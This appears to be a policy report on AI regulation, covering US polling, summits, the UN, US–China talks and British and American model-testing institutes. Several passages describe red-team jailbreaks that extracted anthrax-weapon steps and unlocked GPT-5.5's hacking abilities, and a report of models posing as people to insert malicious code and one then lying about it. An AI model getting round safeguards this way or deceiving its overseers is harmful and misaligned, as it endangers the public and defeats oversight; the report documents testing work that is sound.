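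AI safety includes preventing misuse, so Quinnipiac's result is not an argument against safety rules. The preference for economic concerns matters more, because a government could respond to it with retraining schemes and unemployment benefits without restricting frontier developers.

Opposition to data centres is harder to classify, because a person may object to one over electricity prices, jobs, dislike of technology companies or fear of what the computers inside will do. The AI Policy Institute's survey cannot separate these motives, because its "guardrails" option combined safety requirements, protection against extreme risks and help for workers. The 19-point fall in support for a ban shows that voters wanted some of these measures, but the survey doesn't show which ones.

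Age differences are another reason to read the polls carefully. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those under 35. But when NORC asked about speed, people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 and over. Young adults may like using AI and still fear how quickly it is changing the job market they are entering. The surveys also recruited respondents differently, which could explain some of the contrast.

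### Salience

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, as distinct from their opinion on it. Someone may firmly support compulsory safety tests and still vote for a candidate who opposes them because that candidate promises cheaper petrol. If enough voters do this, a politician can ignore the view of 80% of the public and lose few votes.

Pollsters measure an issue's salience by making people choose between issues. In its *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), for example, Puck asked 1,004 likely voters to pick the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16, and then the second biggest. This is a much stricter test than asking whether an issue is important, since respondents can call any number of issues important.

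AI did not rank near the top of voters' concerns in the November 2026 midterm elections. Voters named the economy, health care and the war with Iran as their top issues in a NORC survey for The Washington Post and others, according to News India Times' *Voters punish Trump with historic swing to Democrats; Ramaswamy defeated in Ohio*. Some of the more than half who named the economy and jobs may have had AI in mind, since people who expect to lose their jobs to AI would naturally choose that answer. The ranking therefore probably understates how much AI matters to people's votes, but mainly as an economic issue.

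AI may become a more important political issue. In June, 74% of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute that they expected it to. They were predicting what other people would care about, so their answers don't show whether AI would decide their own votes.

### Campaigns to halt AI, audit it or keep it out of town

New advocacy organisations are pressing Congress to act, but they do not all want the same thing. In the first week of December 2026, Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. It has a budget of at least a million dollars and is modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that Congress moves slowly and that a pause would give it time to write good laws. He expects support for the "let it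 rip" position among politicians to collapse suddenly once it starts to weaken.

A minority of the public supports Irreplaceable's central demand, if Quinnipiac's 30% is a fair guide, although another 47% want companies to slow down. The campaign also began a month after an election, so members of the House will not face voters again until 2028. It can still influence them before then, but they have less reason to fear it.

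The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asks for a milder measure, compulsory audits of all frontier developers. This is close to the independent standards that 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported. Nat Purser, who directs the institute's US policy work, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier, because the public had become more engaged and several states had passed their own laws.

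Opposition to data centres has had the most visible effect on elections. Local residents can see a data centre, unlike a dangerous capability in a model, and can ask their representatives to stop it. Mint's *US midterm election results* reports that Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor of Texas, wants to halt new data centres there until stricter rules are in place. A pause in Texas might slow AI development slightly by making computing power scarcer, but companies could build elsewhere, and a pause would not require anyone to test a model.

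### The November 2026 midterm

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers tackling global problems. They won Senate seats in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina that Republicans had long held.

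Most explanations of the election result do not cite AI as a cause. The Associated Press's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes it to frustration over high prices, the Iran war and government corruption. According to the Associated Press's *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026), most voters appeared to blame the administration for high costs, and about 7 in 10 said Congress was not doing enough to check the president.

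The most specific evidence that AI affected an election comes from Ohio. Jon Husted, the Republican senator, lost to Sherrod Brown after struggling to overcome voters' anger over data centres, according to Mint. He also suffered from a negative advertisement broadcast by his own party's candidate for governor and from a terrible year for Republicans everywhere, so it is impossible to say whether he lost because of data centres.

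Wiblin calls AI "maybe the fourth or fifth most significant driver" of the backlash. This is his own judgement rather than a survey result, and because he wants Congress to slow AI development, he has an interest in AI having mattered. His ranking is plausible, given how often data centres came up in major races, but NORC's September poll gives some reason to doubt it, since voters trusted the two parties almost equally on AI. If voters saw little difference between the parties, dislike of AI could hurt incumbents like Husted, but it is harder to see how it would have produced a national swing to the Democrats.

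There is little sign that money decided the result either. According to Mint, Republicans had a major financial advantage, with support from Trump's political action committee and from Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, and candidates backed by influential corporate interests also lost. But Musk has many reasons to support Republicans, so not everything he spends should be counted as money against AI regulation.

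Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. If he is right, the events of 2026 changed politicians' views more than those of the general public, whose survey answers were much the same in September as in the spring.

### Whether public demand proves neglect

Wiblin says government policy on AI is "massively out of sync" with what voters say they want. On some points he is clearly right about the United States. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review, yet the accord Trump signed with AI companies in September is voluntary. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, an idea that politicians in Washington keep proposing.

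Whether this amounts to neglect is less clear. Most of the polls measure what people want, not what they think the government has done. One exception is an April 2025 Quinnipiac poll in which 69% said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. But "the use of AI" includes faked videos and chatbots for children, so we do not know how many of that 69% were thinking of severe harm. The 67% disapproval of Trump's handling of AI is weaker evidence than it seems, because 60% of midterm voters disapproved of him in general.

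People who want regulation may also doubt that the government can provide it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it. The Gallup result is a better argument for a law requiring independent tests than for a large new testing agency.

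An administration that devotes most of its attention to prices and a war is following voters' priorities, which partly justifies giving AI risk less attention. But a severe risk is no smaller because few people vote on it. If 80% of Americans opposed safety testing, a government with good evidence of danger would still be at fault for ignoring that evidence. Popular support for testing likewise cannot prove that a government is neglecting a risk, because the public may be wrong about how serious the risk is.

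The polls are better evidence that Washington is unresponsive to voters than that it neglects AI safety. Trump argues that slowing down would give China an advantage, and a majority of voters have considered that trade-off and still want stricter rules. A president may overrule the public on such a question, but polls cannot show whether his officials examined the risk properly first. They are also not evidence about governments outside the United States.

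## International summits, the United Nations and the US–China talks

The declarations signed at international AI summits are a better guide than American polls to what other governments have done about AI risk. Governments held four large summits between November 2023 and February 2026. None produced a treaty, so no court can enforce the results, but the declarations record what many governments were willing to say together.

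| Summit | Main text | Who signed | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Further cooperation, with no deadline |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 10 countries and the EU (not China); 16 companies, later 20 | Companies to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 |
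| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 61 countries and organisations, including China; the US and UK refused | Nothing specific |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and organisations, including the US, China, the UK and the EU | Nothing; all its initiatives are voluntary |

Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

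### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anybody intended it. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned "unintended issues of control". They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national policies to address them, though each country could choose its own.

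China signed the declaration but was not in the smaller group that discussed safety testing on the summit's second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), that group consisted of ten countries, the EU and developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The word "safety" occurs 12 times in the body of the Bletchley text. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) does not contain "safety" or "risk", but it contains "voluntary" 10 times. One of its sentences looks like a rewrite of the older text. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of the potential risks was "especially urgent", and in New Delhi they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

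Word counts exaggerate the change somewhat. "Security" can cover much of what "safety" used to, and Britain's testing institute kept its tests when it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. The New Delhi text also had to suit three times as many signatories, many of them poorer countries that are more worried about having no access to AI than about losing control of it. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes India's approach as widening the agenda to include development. But the declaration did not keep a paragraph on catastrophic harm, which it could have done while widening the agenda.

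Money had meanwhile become a main attraction of the summits. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI around the Paris summit. The New Delhi summit ended with a "$200 billion boost" (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026), and India's technology minister claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments (NewsX, *What is Delhi AI Declaration*, 2026). Companies in New Delhi also voluntarily promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026). These measures are useful but would not prevent a severe accident.

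### The case Vance made in Paris

The emphasis was already clearly shifting away from frontier risks at the Paris summit, although The Week counts it among the summits that emphasised them. On 11 February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

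Vance argued that AI could bring about a new industrial revolution, and that heavy regulation might kill the industry just as it was taking off. If he is right, caution also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a treatment that AI would have helped to find. He also distrusted the companies asking for rules, and said that when a large incumbent requests safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. He complained that European laws on data protection and online content already imposed heavy costs, especially on smaller firms. He wanted governments to concentrate on the opportunity, though he did not dismiss every safety concern.

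The argument about incumbents is a good one against rules that every developer must follow, since a start-up can afford fewer lawyers than Google, but it is much weaker against rules that apply only to the few companies training frontier models. It also concerns the motives of the people giving the warnings, and a company can warn of a real danger for selfish reasons. Vance said little about whether AI might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. His speech shows that the administration had a considered view on regulation, but it is poor evidence that anyone had examined the severe risks and found them small.

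Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for almost the opposite reason. Its government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A year later both countries signed the New Delhi Declaration, which committed them to even less.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. This promise is the easiest summit outcome to check because it had a deadline.

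AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments. Each company promises to set its own safeguards and risk thresholds and to explain how it chose the thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". It also promises to assess its models against these thresholds before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. If no safeguards can keep a model's risk below a threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy it.

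Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 of the 20 as having published a framework by March 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Ten of the 12 were among the original 16 signatories. The deadline seems to have encouraged companies to publish, since only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before the Seoul summit.

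The other eight companies did not catch up over the rest of 2025. The December version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Some of these companies have a partial excuse, because the commitments apply only to frontier models. Inflection, for example, had largely stopped competing at the frontier by then. That excuse is harder to accept from Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, or Zhipu, one of China's leading ones.

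Publishing a framework did not necessarily fulfil the promise either. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, found that most signatories had not fulfilled it in full. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Meta and xAI among them, although both had published something. This standard is strict, but the companies had agreed to every part of the promise.

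The companies that missed the deadline do not appear to have faced any official consequence. The commitments contain no penalty and assign nobody to judge compliance. The UK government last updated its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), three days before the deadline, to add new signatories. Two non-governmental groups, METR and the Midas Project, tracked which companies had delivered.

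The companies that did publish can also rewrite their frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. The Seoul text allows a company's approach to "evolve" as long as the company explains the change publicly, so a company can weaken its framework without clearly breaking the agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

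The institute's finding suggests that the prospect of a law influenced companies more than the promise did. The Seoul commitments were still useful to legislators, because by the time California and the EU wrote rules for safety frameworks, a dozen companies had already shown that they could produce one.

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, with resolution 79/325. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them, and no more than two may share a nationality. The panel is to assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities every year, without recommending particular policies. Its mandate excludes military uses.

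The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss such evidence and compare their policies. The resolution scheduled it for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its chairs write a non-binding summary of the discussion.

The United States opposed the panel. In February 2026 the Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Governments had agreed in principle to create such a panel 17 months earlier, in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

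The panel worked faster once it existed. In September it published its view of the Hugging Face attack, about two months after the event, which is the kind of work a scientific panel is meant to do. But it has no power to demand OpenAI's records, so it relies on what companies and outside investigators disclose.

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council and warned, according to the Associated Press, that AI could be a risk to all. The Council had first discussed AI in July 2023, when one of Anthropic's founders addressed it. It is the only UN body that can impose binding obligations on every member state, but the briefing imposed none. The United States and China can each veto a binding resolution, and Trump rejected international control of AI at the General Assembly in September 2026.

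### The US–China dialogue

Two days after the briefing, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Their officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

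The two governments described the new agreement differently. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the talks as a dialogue on artificial intelligence "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits". Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman also used the term "artificial intelligence" when he called the dialogue an "important pathway" and asked for the UN to have a central role in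 governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

The choice of officials could matter more than the difference over the name. China's commerce ministry said that a first AI dialogue had already taken place in September, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaks for the American side. Trade negotiators have the advantage of regular contact with each other and access to their leaders. But they also bargain over tariffs and computer chips, and a dispute about either could delay work on safety.

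Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

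It is doubtful that the exchange due by November took place. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as pending. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But the leaders discussed many subjects, and neither government seems to have announced a separate session for specialists to compare testing methods, though one could have taken place without publicity.

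According to Bessent, the Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding on military AI. He first said the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second version would allow a general to approve an offensive and then leave an AI system to choose every target, which the first would forbid. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

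The incident channel has a similar problem. According to EconoTimes, public statements do not make clear who will staff it, how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, or what happens afterward. A hotline can still be useful without detailed rules. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company, an early call from Washington could stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. But Washington can only pass on what it knows, and after discovering the Medicare breach, OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia. Unless developers have to report such incidents promptly to their own governments, the victim may well find out before any warning arrives.

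The two countries continue to compete. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Such competition is compatible with sincere talks, since rivals need a hotline more than friendly countries do. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether safety was dropped or moved

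Diplomacy over these three years can be read as governments giving up on safety and turning to investment. The summits fit this reading well. Governments dropped the word "safety" from the summits' name and then from their declaration, while using the summits to announce data centres.

The other reading, which has some merit, is that safety work moved from the summits into permanent bodies better suited to it. At Bletchley, governments promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and they kept that promise. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, and its scientists have since run joint tests of AI models. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,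 but its purpose is still testing. The *International AI Safety Report* also began at Bletchley and has continued even though the summits' focus has moved away from safety. A summit lasts only a few days, so a standing group of scientists is probably better able to study how models behave.

At Seoul, governments also set out to agree on thresholds at which a model's risks become too severe, and to develop proposals with companies and researchers before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration contained such thresholds, and none of the permanent bodies took over the task. The UN panel is not allowed to recommend policies, the network of institutes compares test methods, and the US and China have yet to agree in their talks on what counts as an incident.

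The second reading is therefore right about research but not about limits. Governments now share a much better account of what frontier models can do than they did in 2023, but they have not agreed on any result that should stop a company from releasing a model. The Seoul commitments left that decision to the companies, and no international agreement has changed this since.

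## The British and American institutes that test AI models

International agreements leave the decision to release a model to its developer, so about the most a government can do beforehand is find out what the model is capable of. Britain and the United States both founded institutes for this purpose in November 2023. The British institute now has about eight times as much money as the American one, although most leading developers are American. Neither institute has the legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

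| | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023 | US AI Safety Institute, 2023 |
| Changes of name | February 2025 | 2025 and 2026 |
| Place in government | Directorate of the science ministry | Division of the Commerce Department |
| Annual budget | About £66 million before the October 2026 Budget | $10 million |
| Staff | About 100 in May 2026 | Far fewer; no permanent director |
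| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Publication | Regular | Stopped by August 2026 |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

### From a task force to two institutes

Britain started first. In April 2023, a month after the pause letter, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government promised £100 million for a task force on the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT. It was soon named the Frontier AI Taskforce, and at the time of the Bletchley summit Sunak turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Now called the AI Security Institute, it is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so its researchers have no special legal independence.

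The US Commerce Department set up its own AI Safety Institute the same month, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement methods and technical standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release.

Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, that the British institute would use "security" instead. The institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A new team would study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office.

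The timing made this look like a concession to Washington, and perhaps it partly was, but Kyle said the institute's work would not change. In his speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he also listed how AI could undermine human control among the subjects the institute's scientists were studying.

The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Its funding, leadership and publications are better evidence than its name of how seriously the government takes it.

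### Money and staff

AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million and received £240 million from the government in 2025, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint. The £240 million probably covers several years, since it is a little over three and a half times the annual budget. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express, gives a total of £360 million in government backing and roughly 100 employees, who come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

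CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Both sums are tiny compared with what companies spend on building models, but testing a model costs much less than training one. AISI has enough people to form its own view of a new model, and by DSIT's count it has tested more than 30 advanced models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, and credits AISI with attracting skilled staff to government on lower salaries than companies pay.

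The October 2026 Budget added £120 million for AISI, as HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced. It is unclear how many years the money will cover. Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%, and over five years by a little over a third.

Much of the rest of the new security money pays for defences. The government will spend £165 million on a biosecurity programme, £70 million on a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million on AI-assisted cyber defence. 10 Downing Street puts the Budget's total for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils at £500 million. That total probably includes AISI's £120 million, which would be about a quarter of it.

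These defences are worth having whatever the government does about developers, since somebody will eventually misuse a powerful model. But the biosecurity programme increases Britain's dependence on the companies whose models AISI tests. It includes a £100 million laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. A minister thinking of forcing either company to do something would have to consider whether that company might stop providing credits.

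### A test of GPT-5.5

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. OpenAI gave the institute access before launch, although no law required it to. Because access is voluntary, a developer can also decide when the testers get a model and which version they see.

Testers examine what a model can do, such as how far it can get with a cyberattack, and whether its safeguards stop ordinary users from using it that way. AISI tests the safeguards with a red team, a group of experts who act as attackers. In a demonstration for The New York Times, the team asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. The team then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a list of materials and step-by-step instructions.

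Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the red team needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, meaning a general method of getting round its safeguards. Anyone who knew this method could have used the model's full hacking abilities.

The institute then tells the company. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed this. According to the testers, the version OpenAI was about to launch blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. AISI could not run the tests it needed to check the final version, but OpenAI released the model anyway. In its published findings, AISI reported the jailbreak and said it had not verified the fix.

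Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This is slightly unfair, because OpenAI also had outside testers, although it chose them itself. The more serious problem is that blocking the known jailbreaks does not rule out others. AISI's experts had found the first in less than a working day, so it was reasonable to want them to spend a few more days looking for a second.

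Six hours was a fairly good result by industry standards. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which presents AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, says that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. The test was also useful because OpenAI learned of a dangerous weakness before criminals could use it.

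AISI can work quickly when it has access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but did not release it to the public because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement.

The institute also studies what models do without being asked. In August it reported that models including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had posed as real people to try to insert malicious code into real software, according to GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance*. When asked why, one model falsely claimed that it had made a mistake and fixed it.

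Such behaviour is harder to test than a jailbreak. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and miss any serious mistakes it made along the way.

### When the White House interrupted access

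Britain's access to new models proved fragile in September 2026. On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Prime Minister Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release the week before.

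Two weeks later, news outlets reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI new models until American authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Anthropic said that the model in question, Claude Mythos 5.1, was available only to a set of American organisations. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

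The White House had a serious reason for the policy, since a model that finds software flaws is most useful to whoever gets it first. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing such models with partners. But the policy also meant that AISI could not publish an early independent finding about a model unless the US government allowed it access.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report of the American request and the return of access. AISI waited more than a month for Anthropic's model, which the company had withheld by 9 September.

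NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". British officials had negotiated well, but Washington could make the same request when the next model is ready.

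### If a developer refuses access or ignores a finding

British law does not require developers to let AISI test their models. If a developer refuses, the institute can tell ministers and Parliament, and ministers can complain to the company or, as they did in October, negotiate with the company's home government. For example, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Anthropic's latest model. He added that its "trusted relationships" still let it test models that represented jumps in ability across the industry.

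Much the same applies to a company that ignores a finding. AISI can repeat the warning to ministers, help the security agencies prepare, and publish enough to embarrass the company without giving attackers instructions.

AISI still has some influence, because a company that ignored a serious warning would look terrible if somebody later used the flaw to cause harm. But AISI also needs the company to share its next model, which gives it a reason to avoid offending the company. A tester with a legal right of access would have less reason to avoid offending companies. There is no sign that AISI has softened its findings, and it did publish the gap in the GPT-5.5 test.

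CAISI cannot stop a release either. But earlier in 2026 the American government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. The legal basis for this was unclear. In August a group of senators asked the administration which legal authorities it intended to use for such restrictions, and what public standards it would use to judge whether a model was dangerous enough to restrict (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

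Otherwise, the companies decide. On 30 November, the day Burnham warned Parliament, Anthropic's chief executive said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. No government appears to have ordered the delay, and Anthropic could presumably have chosen a shorter one or none at all.

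### The letter of 29 November

Burnham based his warning on a four-page letter from AISI's directors, which he asked them to publish. They wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They believed this had brought "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, "a lot closer in recent months".

According to The Straits Times, they also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Together with their tentative conclusion that AI could outpace human control, this makes the letter one of the gravest warnings about AI that any government has published.

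The institute's proposals are much milder. Seven weeks before the letter, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now arise earlier, while developers are still building a model. The institute proposed to work with industry on best practice that might later become formal standards, and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

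A research institute can reasonably leave new laws to ministers. Burnham's main proposal is a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. It would be based on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI out of the hands of criminals. AISI was to publish proposed standards before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the 2027 summit before acting, but he did not announce a law that would bind frontier developers in the meantime.

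### Why Britain has no frontier AI law

Burnham's party, Labour, pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 election manifesto, as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Kyle also said that Labour would work to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, according to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. More than two years after the election, the government has not introduced a bill to do either.

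Politics is part of the explanation. GlobalCapital points out that Sunak's government was near its end when it signed the Bletchley Declaration, and that Keir Starmer's government, which replaced it in 2024, had promised economic growth. Ministers feared that new rules would slow a promising industry, so they left existing regulators to oversee AI in their own fields. LabourList blames competing priorities, which suggests that the government never considered the bill urgent enough.

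The government also made the practical argument that it already got what a law would have required. In August 2026 Narayan said he would consider compulsory testing before release if it became necessary, but that the priority was public safety and not "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*. He called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique". Five weeks later Davey asked in Parliament why AISI did not have Anthropic's newest model.

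That weakened the argument, but a British law might not have helped. Parliament could require companies to have a model tested before selling it in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it would not have had to submit the model. A strict law might even encourage companies to launch later in Britain, or to send lawyers instead of engineers to meetings with AISI. Britain has to take these risks seriously because it is a small country regulating foreign companies.

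Duties that do not depend on a test before release have smaller drawbacks. Britain could require any developer that sells models there to report serious incidents, let independent auditors check its safety practices, and show that it has dealt with any weakness AISI finds. OpenAI would then have had to show someone outside the company that it had fixed GPT-5.5. Burnham's guardrails for the G20 include quick reporting of incidents and independent checks, and he could ask Parliament for both without waiting for the other members.

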